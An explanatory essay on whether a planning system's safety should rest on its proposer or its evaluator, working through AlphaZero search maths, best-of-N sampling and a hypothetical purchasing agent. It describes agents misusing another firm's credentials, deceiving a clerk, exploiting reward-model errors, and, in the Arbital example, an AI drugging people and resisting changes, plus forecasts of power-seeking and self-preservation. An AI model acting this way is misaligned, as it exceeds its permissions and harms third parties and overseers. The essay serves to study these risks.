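# Should the safety of a planning system rest on the part that proposes plans or the part that evaluates them?

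## What are a proposer and an evaluator, and why ask which one should carry safety?

Many planning systems in artificial intelligence have a proposer, which generates candidate plans, and an evaluator, which scores them. The system then acts on a candidate that scored well. Chess programs work this way, and so do programs that write mathematical proofs and many software agents built on language models. Researchers who want such systems to be safe disagree about whether to focus on building a proposer that seldom or never generates harmful plans or an evaluator that reliably gives them low scores.

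The division is nearly as old as the field. In Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. Having the test does not give us the generator. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves, so chess programs generate ordinary moves and judge them with measures that Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous".

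### The terms

A *plan* is whatever the system might carry out or deliver, such as a move, a sequence of actions, a proof or an answer. The *proposer* is the part that generates candidate plans, or single steps of them. It is also called the generator, actor or policy. The *proposer prior* is the set of probabilities with which it suggests each plan or action before any evaluation. "Prior" does not have its Bayesian meaning here, a distinction that Grill and colleagues' *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes in a footnote. The prior's *support* is the set of plans with probability above zero.

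The *evaluator* is the part that scores candidates. Different subfields call it a value function, critic, grader or reward model. Most evaluators return a number, but a *verifier* is an evaluator that only accepts or rejects candidates. It checks them against a criterion called the *specification*, which may differ from what people want. *Evaluator error* is the difference between the score a plan receives and its true worth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this error a separate value for every pair of prompt and response, so an evaluator can be accurate on average and still far off on the one plan the system picks.

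A selection rule and a search budget connect the parts. The *selection rule* turns scores into a decision, for instance "take the highest" or "take the first that passes". The *search budget* is the number of candidates or simulations the system may examine before it acts. The order in which candidates appear matters mainly because real machines have a limited budget. For that reason, Newell and Simon located much of a system's intelligence in the generator's ability to produce likely solutions early. They observed that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, because grandmasters consider so few moves at each point.

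### Three systems with the two parts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single neural network, which takes a position s and computes two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The list p contains move probabilities and is the proposer prior, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens to a "first glance" at the board. The number v is the evaluator's score, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Many authors refer to a policy network and a value network even when, as in AlphaZero, one network produces both outputs.

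The program chooses a move through a tree search that uses both outputs and explores possible continuations in repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks forward, favouring moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position new to the search, the program runs the network to get p and v, then uses v to update the averages of all the moves on the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. In match play, it makes the move with the most visits, whatever its average value. Since good values attract visits, a move that looked poor at first can overtake one that looked promising. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats such corrections as the main benefit of search, since the network learns little from searches that mostly repeat its first preferences.

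The prior lets the search examine far fewer positions. AlphaZero played a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and did not lose a game, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit the network with steering the search towards the most promising lines.

Best-of-N sampling is much simpler. The proposer is a language model, which defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt x. The evaluator is a reward model r(x, y), which scores response y to that prompt. The system draws N responses independently from the proposer's distribution, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. N is the search budget. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger N raises the expected reward, with diminishing returns, but requires more computation to generate the responses.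 Since earlier draws don't affect later ones, the proposer influences the result only through how often it produces each kind of response.

Developers commonly train reward models on human comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and say which they prefer. Training then fits scores to these choices, modeling the probability that a person prefers the first response as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Because the formula uses only differences, Liu and colleagues conclude that the comparisons determine the relative scores of responses to a prompt but not the absolute level of any score. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a response is acceptable, since it may only be better than other unacceptable responses.

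A pass-or-fail verifier does make that kind of judgement, within the limits of its specification. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) use a language model, which they too call the proposer, to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A compiler tests each proof and returns any error messages to the proposer, which tries again until a proof passes or the budget of attempts runs out. Unlike best-of-N, this loop changes the proposer's probabilities, because each new attempt takes account of the last failure. On 100 problems from a benchmark of university competition mathematics, this feedback improved results more than any other component the team added.

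The criterion can be very strict. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark for machine-checked mathematics, a proof counts as a solution only if it uses no forbidden axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Such checks can handle very long code, and they covered 17 million lines in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But code can compile without proving the intended theorem, so Requena and colleagues add a second language model that reviews each proof after it compiles.

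Some systems use both kinds of evaluator. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a language model whose answers go first to a reward model that uses few resources and then, if they look promising, to a verifier that uses many. Total resource use is the number of candidates times the resources needed to generate and score one, plus the number of verifier calls times the resources needed for one call. "More search" can therefore mean more candidates or more verifier calls, and the best mix varies from prompt to prompt.

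The proposer and evaluator are separate roles, but they need not run on separate hardware or even be separate models. One method in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) separates them with two prompts. The first asks for exactly three candidates for the next few actions, without scores, and the second asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each. The planner in *GRASP* (2026) keeps the roles further apart. A language model scores each complete plan in its own isolated context, and the system takes the plan with the highest score. In AlphaZero, the two parts even train each other. The search uses v to decide where to direct its visits, and the visit counts then become the training target for p, so a mistake in the evaluator can end up in the proposer.

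### A purchasing agent

A hypothetical company uses a software agent to buy supplies. The agent's proposer generates plans, its evaluator scores them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. One in 10,000 proposed plans gets the supplies by using credentials the agent was never given, such as another firm's account with the supplier. The evaluator scores plans only on cost and delivery time.

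Suppose the score is minus the dollars spent, minus 100 for each day of waiting. An ordinary plan that costs $4,000 and takes three days scores −4,300. The plan that uses the other firm's account costs the company nothing and delivers the next day, so it scores −100. If it is among the candidates and the rest are ordinary plans like the first, it gets the highest score. That score is correct about price and delivery, but because of what it leaves out, it is far above the plan's true value to the company.

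The company can stop the plan in two ways. The first is to train the agent to propose it less often. If one in 10,000 proposals misuses credentials, an agent that draws 100 plans independently has about a 1% chance of including at least one that does. If further training cuts the frequency to one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.01%. The plan's score doesn't change, so the agent still chooses the plan when it comes up.

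Or the company can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that uses credentials nobody issued to the agent. In this example, any penalty above 4,200 puts the plan behind the ordinary one. The proposer still suggests the plan as often as before, so stopping it depends entirely on the evaluator recognising it. The evaluator might not penalise a plan that reads "order through the existing account" without saying whose account.

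Lowering a plan's probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million is a *soft restriction*. The proposer can still generate the plan, so a larger search budget can still find it. A *hard restriction* sets the probability to zero, so no amount of search over the proposer's candidates will find the plan. AlphaZero uses both. Its chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, many of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, so the search never considers an illegal move. A legal move that the network rates poorly gets a small probability. During training, the program adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search so that such moves get some exploration too.

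A hard restriction is often a test that the designer has moved from the evaluator into the proposer. Newell and Simon illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator guesses numbers for X, and a test rejects the wrong ones. A better generator makes only changes that preserve the solution, such as subtracting CX from both sides, so expressions that don't preserve it "will never be generated". For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an ordering tool that always logs in with the agent's own account and has no field for any other.

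Such a restriction needs a rule for what to exclude. The rules of chess define illegal moves, but ordinary language has no equally precise definition of "misuses credentials". Training a language model also doesn't by itself reduce the probability of any response to zero. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual output layer keeps each of those above zero, even if only slightly. To get a probability of exactly zero, the designer has to add something, such as a mask over certain outputs or a tool that cannot perform the action.

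A proposer can also assign zero probability to good plans. Dughmi and colleagues assume throughout that the generator gives acceptable answers some positive probability, since otherwise no generate-and-verify procedure can succeed. If the company's ordering tool cannot express a good plan, improving the evaluator will not make the tool propose it.

### Two views of where safety belongs

On one view, safety has to depend on the evaluator. The proposer's prior decides which candidates the system examines first, and with a small budget that may determine which plan it chooses. With a larger budget, the system also reaches unlikely candidates, and the scores decide among them. In AlphaZero's search, for example, Grill and colleagues show that the prior's influence shrinks as simulations accumulate. If one in ten thousand of a purchasing agent's proposed plans misuses credentials, the agent should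 expect about a hundred such plans in a million draws. If such plans were a hundred times rarer, a hundred times as much search would find as many. People who hold this view expect search to keep getting stronger, so they conclude that making a plan unlikely to be proposed only delays the problem, and that the evaluator has to penalize whatever the system must avoid.

On the other view, limits on the proposer stay useful however good search becomes. Every real system stops searching at some point, usually before a sufficiently rare plan has come up. The evaluator's scores also contain errors, and a wider search has more chances to find a plan that is rated far too highly. Liu and colleagues note that in best-of-N, a larger N may make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A harmful plan that never reaches the evaluator does no damage, even if the evaluator would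 have scored it wrongly. People who hold this view still think the evaluator matters, but they want to restrict the plans it can choose from.

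## How much search does it take to override a proposer's prior?

The amount of search needed to override a proposer's prior depends on the search method. A system that samples complete plans needs a number of samples proportional to the plan's rarity under the proposer. AlphaZero's tree search can need far more simulations than that to try a single rare move. But if the evaluator can recognise each good step of a long plan, searching step by step takes far less search than sampling complete plans.

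### Drawing complete plans

Suppose the proposer generates a particular plan with probability p. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the plan appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same formula for a language model that makes repeated attempts at a problem. If one in 10,000 of the purchasing agent's plans misuses credentials, the chance of drawing at least one such plan is about 1% at N = 100, 63% at N = 10,000 and 99% at N = 46,000. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on Np, so training that makes such plans a hundred times rarer raises the number of draws needed for a 99% chance from 46,000 to 4.6 million.

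Np also limits the harm. Best-of-N can return only plans that the proposer drew, so it returns a harmful plan of probability p with probability at most Np, however badly the evaluator misjudges it. Within that limit, the evaluator determines how often the plan is returned. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a small Llama model answered mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a reward model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. More samples override the proposer's prior only if the evaluator ranks the rare plan first, whether or not that ranking is correct.

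The formula holds for a single prompt but not for an average over many prompts. On a set of programming problems, the smallest Gemma model that Brown and colleagues tested solved 0.02% with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance per attempt, the formula would give 86%. Most of the problems must therefore have had a much lower chance than the average, and a few a much higher one. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this spread explains why average success rises slowly even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N + 1). After 99 attempts the average is still 1%, while the failure rate on a problem with p = 0.5 is 1 in 2^99.

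So a plan that makes up one in 10,000 samples overall may be common on a few prompts and almost never appear on many others. On those others, sampling may not find the plan in practice, even though its probability is above zero. Brown and colleagues point out that unlimited sampling would eventually solve every problem if the model gave every sequence some probability, but eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

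### AlphaZero's selection rule

Tree search doesn't draw its candidates independently. In a position s, each AlphaZero simulation picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(s, a) is the average score the evaluator has given so far to positions reached through a, and P(s, a) is the proposer's prior. N is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and n(a) is the number of those that took a. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus. An action's bonus grows with √N while simulations take other actions, and shrinks each time a simulation takes that action.

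After 100 simulations with c = 1.25, a favourite move with a prior of 0.6, an average value of 0.5 and 80 visits scores 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59. An untried move with a prior of 0.01 and a starting value of 0 scores 0.125, so the search tries the favourite again next.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game instead of starting from the rules. In the paper's full rule, c grows slowly, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 simulations and 3.06 after 100,000.

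### The shrinking penalty for leaving the prior

DeepMind's engineers designed this rule by hand, and Grill and colleagues later found a simpler description of what it does. As simulations accumulate, the share of visits that each action receives approaches the distribution y that maximises

(average value under y) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

KL(P, y) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far y departs from the prior P, and |A| is the number of available actions. The search approximately maximises value minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the prior. With c = 1.25 and ten actions, λ is about 0.15 at 50 simulations, 0.044 at 800 and 0.004 at 100,000. (MuZero's growing c would make the last figure about 0.01.) For large N, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as much search cuts it to about a tenth.

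The distribution that solves this problem is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one action has a prior of 0.1% and a value of 0.6, while nine others share the rest of the prior and each have a value of 0.5. The formula gives the rare action 0.3% of the probability at 50 simulations, 56% at 800 and 96% at 100,000. A modest advantage in value is enough to overturn a prior of 999 to 1.

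The penalty is so easy to overcome because KL(P, y) mainly penalises taking probability away from actions that the prior favours, and hardly depends on how unlikely the new choice was. Moving half the probability to an action with a prior of one in a thousand gives a penalty of 0.685 nats, compared with 0.693 for a prior of one in a million. The reverse divergence, KL(y, P), would give 2.8 and 6.2.

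To test their account, Grill and colleagues changed a scaled-down MuZero to use the exact solution in place of visit counts. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact version did much better with 5 simulations per move, where visit counts are a coarse approximation. The two versions performed comparably from about 24 simulations. In automated theorem proving, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) compared a search policy of this kind with AlphaZero's original rule and found that each worked better on some kinds of problem. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) treats Grill and colleagues' result as a retrospective justification for AlphaZero's formula and derives new search rules from it.

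The 56% figure for 800 simulations comes from a formula that takes the values Q as known, but a real search learns an action's value only by trying it.

### When a rare action gets its first try

The selection rule gives a rough estimate of when that happens. This is a calculation from the formula, not a published measurement. Suppose the program gives untried actions a value of 0 and the best action so far has a value of 0.5. An untried action has n(a) = 0, so its score is 1.25 · p · √N. Ignoring the small bonus of the best action, a simulation first picks the rare one when 1.25 · p · √N exceeds 0.5, which happens at about

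N = (0.4 / p)²

An action with a prior of 0.01 gets its first try after about 1,600 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 160,000. Making an action ten times less likely under the prior therefore multiplies the necessary search by a hundred here, compared with ten in best-of-N.

AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so trying the rare action once is also not enough to get it chosen. If the action turns out to be worth 0.6, nearly all later simulations go to it, but it still needs more visits than the favourite. When the favourite has received most of the first 160,000 visits, that takes roughly another 160,000. Grill and colleagues also note that after a search finds a promising continuation, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the discovery.

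The estimate depends heavily on the value a program assigns to untried actions. MuZero starts them at 0. The chess program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) treats them as losses, worth −1. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses the average value of the actions already tried, which may be close to the value of the best one. The table applies the same calculation to three starting values, with c fixed at 1.25 and the best action worth 0.5. The last column gives the number of independent draws needed for a 63% chance of at least one appearance.

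| Prior of the rare action | First try if untried actions start at 0.5 | If they start at 0 | If they start at −1 | Best-of-N draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 | 1,600 | 14,400 | 100 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 160,000 | 1.4 million | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 16 million | 144 million | 10,000 |

MuZero's growing c also shortens the wait. With a starting value of 0, the search first tries an action with p = 0.001 after about 43,000 simulations instead of 160,000.

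Designers choose the starting value for playing strength. In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave (2021) compared Go programs over 400 games per pairing. With 32 evaluations per move for each program, one with a constant starting value won 13% of its games against one that used the average. With 256, it won under 2%. In a position that the program is winning, the average is above 0, so the stronger choice also makes the search try low-prior moves earlier. A developer who relied on a low prior to keep an action out of the search could lose most of that protection when someone tunes the starting value for reasons unrelated to safety.

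In other variants, running more simulations may not make up for a low prior. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero is not guaranteed to improve on its prior when it runs few simulations. Gumbel AlphaZero, designed to fix this, first samples a limited number k of actions from the prior. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that it then divides all its simulations among those k actions, giving more to the better ones. An action outside the initial sample gets no simulations at the root, however many the program runs.

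*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes a search that allocates simulations in proportion to the prior. With N simulations, an action with prior p receives about pN, so the search first tries it when N is near 1/p, as in best-of-N. An action that receives no simulations ends with a probability of zero.

### What real budgets reach

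Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero one minute per move in its chess match. At 80,000 positions per second, it could search about 4.8 million positions per move, 6,000 times its training budget of 800 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari video games, where performance stopped improving at around 100. Frankston and Howard tested budgets from 32 to 2,048. For language models, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per mathematics or programming problem. On a benchmark of real software issues, they made 250 attempts per issue, which raised the share with at least one successful fix from 15.9% to 56%. They also cite AlphaCode, DeepMind's competitive programming system, which was still improving at a million samples per problem.

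The next table gives the lowest prior at which a plan or action would probably be tried under each of these budgets. For AlphaZero and MuZero, it uses the estimate above, with untried actions valued at 0 and c held fixed. For the others, it uses 1/N.

| System | Budget | Lowest prior likely to get a try |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero on Atari | 50 simulations | 6% |
| AlphaZero in training | 800 simulations | 1.4% |
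| AlphaZero in its chess match | about 4.8 million positions | 0.02% |
| Frankston and Howard, largest test | 2,048 simulations | 0.05% |
| Brown and colleagues, software issues | 250 attempts | 0.4% |
| Brown and colleagues, mathematics and programming | 10,000 samples | 0.01% |
| AlphaCode | 1 million samples | 0.0001% |

At the smaller budgets, the prior still rules out many plans. But these budgets reflect how long computation takes, and that time is falling. Frankston and Howard cut the time for a 2,048-simulation search of one position in the board game Othello from 790 milliseconds to 14 on a desktop graphics card.

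The figures for tree search also apply only to the root, the position in which the program has to move. Simulations spread out as they go deeper, so most later positions receive few of them. At a position with ten available actions and only 20 simulations, λ is still about 0.19. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* notes that there are always many untried actions deep in the tree, so their starting value can affect the result no matter how large the search is.

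### Scoring partial plans

A plan usually has many steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the proposer gives each right step a probability of 0.1. The whole plan then has a probability of one in ten billion, so a system that draws complete plans needs about ten billion draws to get it once. If the evaluator can score partial plans and recognise each right step, the system can draw one step at a time and keep each right step it finds. Each step takes about ten draws, so the whole plan takes about 100.

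Between these extremes, the number of draws needed depends on how often the evaluator gives useful guidance. If it can tell right from wrong only after every second step, the system has to find five pairs at about 100 draws each, or 500 in total. If it can tell only after every fifth step, the system needs two runs of about 100,000 draws. A low prior on the whole plan therefore offers little protection by itself. The plan stays out of reach only when the search faces a long stretch of unlikely steps and the scores don't improve as it gets closer.

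Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove a limit on the search needed for single-player puzzles with a definite goal. If a solution lies d steps deep and the proposer gives the whole path a probability π, their algorithm examines at most (d + 1)/π positions without an evaluator. They also prove that, for any search method, some problems require almost that many. A good evaluator can reduce the search far below (d + 1)/π. In their example, every position has two equally likely continuations and there is a single solution. With a perfect evaluator, the algorithm examines only the d + 1 positions on the right path. For d = 10, it examines 11 positions, compared with an upper bound of more than 10,000 without an evaluator. A poor evaluator can make the search longer than it would be with none.

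The same mathematics applies to unwanted plans. Suppose the purchasing agent can misuse another firm's account only by finding the login details, checking that they work, adding a new delivery address and placing the order. If the evaluator scores only finished plans, the system will seldom draw all four steps together. An evaluator that predicts the final cost from a partial plan may raise the plan's score as soon as the agent has the login details, because the supplies now look free. The search then keeps that step and builds on it. An evaluator that penalised looking for other people's login details would steer the search away from the plan at the first step.

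### Why zero probability survives any budget

When p = 0, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 0 for every N. Grill and colleagues' solution multiplies the prior by another factor, so an action with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever its value. Other planning and learning methods multiply the prior by an exponential of the value, which has the same effect. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* that this kind of update satisfies their condition for improvement only when the prior gives every action a nonzero probability.

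In AlphaZero's selection rule, giving an action a prior of zero does not guarantee that the search will never pick it. The zero prior removes the exploration bonus, but an untried action with a starting value of 0 still scores 0, so the rule would pick it if every other action had a negative score. To exclude the action, the program also has to leave it out of the comparison, as Cazenave's does by looping only over legal moves.

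MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) masks illegal moves only at the root of its search, where it can get the list of legal moves from the real game. Deeper in the search, it relies on the network, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. This also steers the search away from moves that the learned model has never seen. The move MuZero plays is therefore always legal, but only low probabilities discourage illegal moves in the continuations it imagines.

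### Training the proposer on search results

All these estimates hold the prior fixed during one search, but training between searches moves it towards the visit counts, which is called *distillation*. Suppose a move starts with a prior of 0.01 and a long search gives it 20% of the visits. If training raises its prior to 0.2, the next search of a similar position tries it within about ten simulations instead of about 1,600.

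Repeatedly training the proposer on the results of search moves the evaluator's preferences into the proposer. After training, MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means the proposer alone chose the moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the proposer had by then absorbed the benefits of search. Recent planners for simulated robots use the same loop. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) train the proposer to maximise value while penalising it for departing from the planner's choices. Intermediate penalties worked better than either extreme.

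Distillation can also make the proposer less likely to propose an action. If a search never tries an action, its visit count is zero, and training towards the visit counts lowers the action's prior further. Grill and colleagues count this among AlphaZero's weaknesses, since the training target improves only for actions the search has tried at least once. The random noise in AlphaZero's training reduces this problem.

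Language models go through a similar process. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls repeated sampling the backbone of reinforcement learning from verified rewards, in which a model attempts problems many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If a training run samples a million of the purchasing agent's plans and the checker rewards about a hundred that misuse credentials, such plans become more common. The deployed agent can then propose one even if it samples only one plan per request, so limiting search at deployment doesn't undo the effects of search during training.

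### Many deployments act like one large search

A single search over 100 candidates will rarely include a plan with a probability of one in a million. But if 10,000 companies each run one such search, they draw a million candidates in total, and the chance that the plan appears at least once is 63%. If every company's evaluator scores the plan above the alternatives, as in the purchasing example, some company's agent will probably carry it out. With one candidate per request, the plan doesn't need a high score, because the agent acts on whatever the proposer produces.

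Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the general formula for n queries, each with its own probability p_i of producing the behaviour, as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the best-of-N formula again. Typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of showing up in a test of 1,000, and would occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Larger tests help only in proportion to their size. If 10,000 independent responses are all harmless, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful responses is below about 3 in 10,000.

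Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by estimating how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour on each test query, even if it has not yet done so. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to how these extremes grow with the number of queries, and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. In tests where people might seek instructions for dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

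They then applied the method to power-seeking, self-preservation and models copying themselves elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers acknowledge that answers to a synthetic questionnaire are weak evidence of what an agent would do in open-ended work. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests. They also assumed that the queries in both come from the same distribution, which may fail when people who want to misuse a model adapt their queries to it.

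## Why do some argue that only the evaluator matters once search is strong?

A low prior delays the discovery of an unwanted plan, by an amount that depends on the search method. Some alignment researchers argue that, against a strong enough search, delay is all that limits on the proposer can provide. Their argument has four premises:

1. A strong enough search reaches any plan the proposer can express.
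2. Plans that gather resources or remove obstacles score well under many different goals.
3. Blocking one such plan leaves close variants that score almost as well.
4. A proposer too restricted to express any of the variants also loses the novelty that made it useful.

If all four hold, a harmful plan will eventually reach the evaluator, and only its score can stop the system from choosing it.

### What strong search can reach

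Taken literally, the claim about search is false for a system that samples complete plans. If the proposer gives a plan probability 2^−k, finding it takes about 2^k draws, or *k bits of selection*. A million draws provide about 20 bits and a trillion about 40. If each word of a 300-word plan is on average as unpredictable as a coin flip, finding that exact text would take about 2^300 draws, more than any computer could ever make.

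But the argument only requires the search to reach any one plan of a harmful kind. Thousands of different texts describe ordering supplies through another firm's account, and their probabilities add up. If together they make up one in 10,000 of the purchasing agent's proposals, the search will find one in about 10,000 draws on average, which is about 13 bits of selection. If their combined probability is 2^−60, a system drawing a billion plans per second would need about 37 years on average to find one.

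Step-by-step search can reach a harmful plan much sooner if the evaluator gives higher scores to partial plans that lead to it. So the premise is plausible for harmful plans that are fairly common and for rarer ones whose early steps already score well, but it fails for rare plans that score well only when complete.

### Do harmful plans score well under many goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, defends a strong version of this claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). MIRI considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with some weighting by length. We know only that the plan would achieve a technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as running a fast simulation of a whole human brain. MIRI argues that carrying it out would very probably kill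 everyone, though it applies this to the "vast majority" of such plans, not all of them. Achieving such a hard goal usually requires capabilities that can also do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a potential threat and made of usable material.

In this thought experiment, the proposer barely favors any plan over another, and a perfect verifier checks only for success. A real proposer strongly favors some plans, so the result depends on how that bias compares with the higher success rate of harmful plans. Suppose it generates 1,000 modest plans for every plan that seizes resources. On a very hard task, perhaps one in 100,000 modest plans would succeed, compared with one in ten resource-seizing plans. Successful resource-seizing plans would then outnumber successful modest ones by ten to one.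 On an easy task, 90% of modest plans and 99% of resource-seizing plans might succeed, so only about one successful plan in 900 would seize resources.

A bounded task therefore weakens the premise only if the selection rule is also bounded. A system that takes the first plan likely to work will nearly always take a modest one, but a system that compares many plans and takes the one most likely to work will choose a 99% chance of success over a 90% chance, even for a small errand. The purchasing agent's errand is small, but its score is open-ended because every dollar saved counts, so it can raise its score by making someone else pay.

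Alignment researchers also support the premise by counting outcomes. Suppose an agent changes one pixel of a 100-by-100 screen at each of 50 steps. One particular first move ends the run and leaves a single possible history, while any other first move leaves 10,000^49, or 10^196, histories. If every history is equally likely to rank highest under the agent's goal, the top-ranked history will almost certainly be one in which the run continues. Designers don't choose goals at random, though. A person could naturally write a score that rewards finishing the job and then stopping, even though such scores would be extremely rare in this count.

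MIRI replies to the point about real proposers that current training produces systems closer to random draws than to very capable humans. It includes systems trained to imitate people, because a program can predict people without being like them, just as it can predict clouds without being like a cloud. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that training favours simple solutions, so the draw is more accurately described as random among the simple networks that perform well, but the commenter was unsure how much this matters. A preference for simple networks makes the draw less random, but it doesn't establish whether the plans those networks propose are safe.

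### Nearest unblocked strategies

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment and mathematics website Arbital, predicts that when developers forbid a plan they dislike, the system will often move to the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. In its main example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, to pay humans to do it, and to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. After a penalty for persuasion, it goes back to helping with the garbage until it is capable enough to resist further changes, and then it considers altering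 people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose a system maximises a score U_i and settles on a plan X_i that people dislike. People add a penalty P_i to get a new score U_{i+1}, and the behaviour looks acceptable for a while. When the range of possible plans grows, the new best plan, X_{i+1}, differs from X_i only enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital gives three conditions under which a system that is blocked from one plan will turn to a similar one. First, whatever made the search favour the blocked plan must also make it favour similar plans. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because if the centre square is banned, no other square is almost the centre. Third, the system must lack an exact definition of what people want. Chess is rich, but checkmate is exactly defined, so nobody has to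 keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

The first condition matters most for deciding between proposer and evaluator, because it assumes that the evaluator already prefers the blocked plan. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* infers this preference from the system's behaviour, since a system that maximises a reward is unlikely to attempt a plan that the reward ranks low. This inference is reasonable for a system that compares many plans, but weaker for a language model that samples one plan and acts on it, since the model may do something only because its proposer happened to suggest it.

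For the purchasing agent, an ordinary order scores −4,300, and an order through another firm's account scores −100. If the company bans the use of credentials it didn't issue, the agent might trick the other firm's clerk into placing the order, which takes one day longer and scores −200. If the company bans that too, the agent might have the invoice sent to the wrong address, which scores −300. These three plans score well because somebody else pays. Whether the company penalizes a plan or removes it from the proposer, the remaining variants keep their high scores. If the score instead subtracted ten times any amount that another party paid without agreeing to it, all three plans would fall to about −40,000.

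Now suppose the company bans a supplier whose prices and delivery times are average. The agent has no reason to look for a disguised version of that supplier, because other ordinary orders score just as well. A restriction on the proposer can therefore work well against plans that the evaluator doesn't score above the alternatives. When the evaluator does score them higher, it's usually better to correct whatever raises their score, as supporters of the evaluator view recommend.

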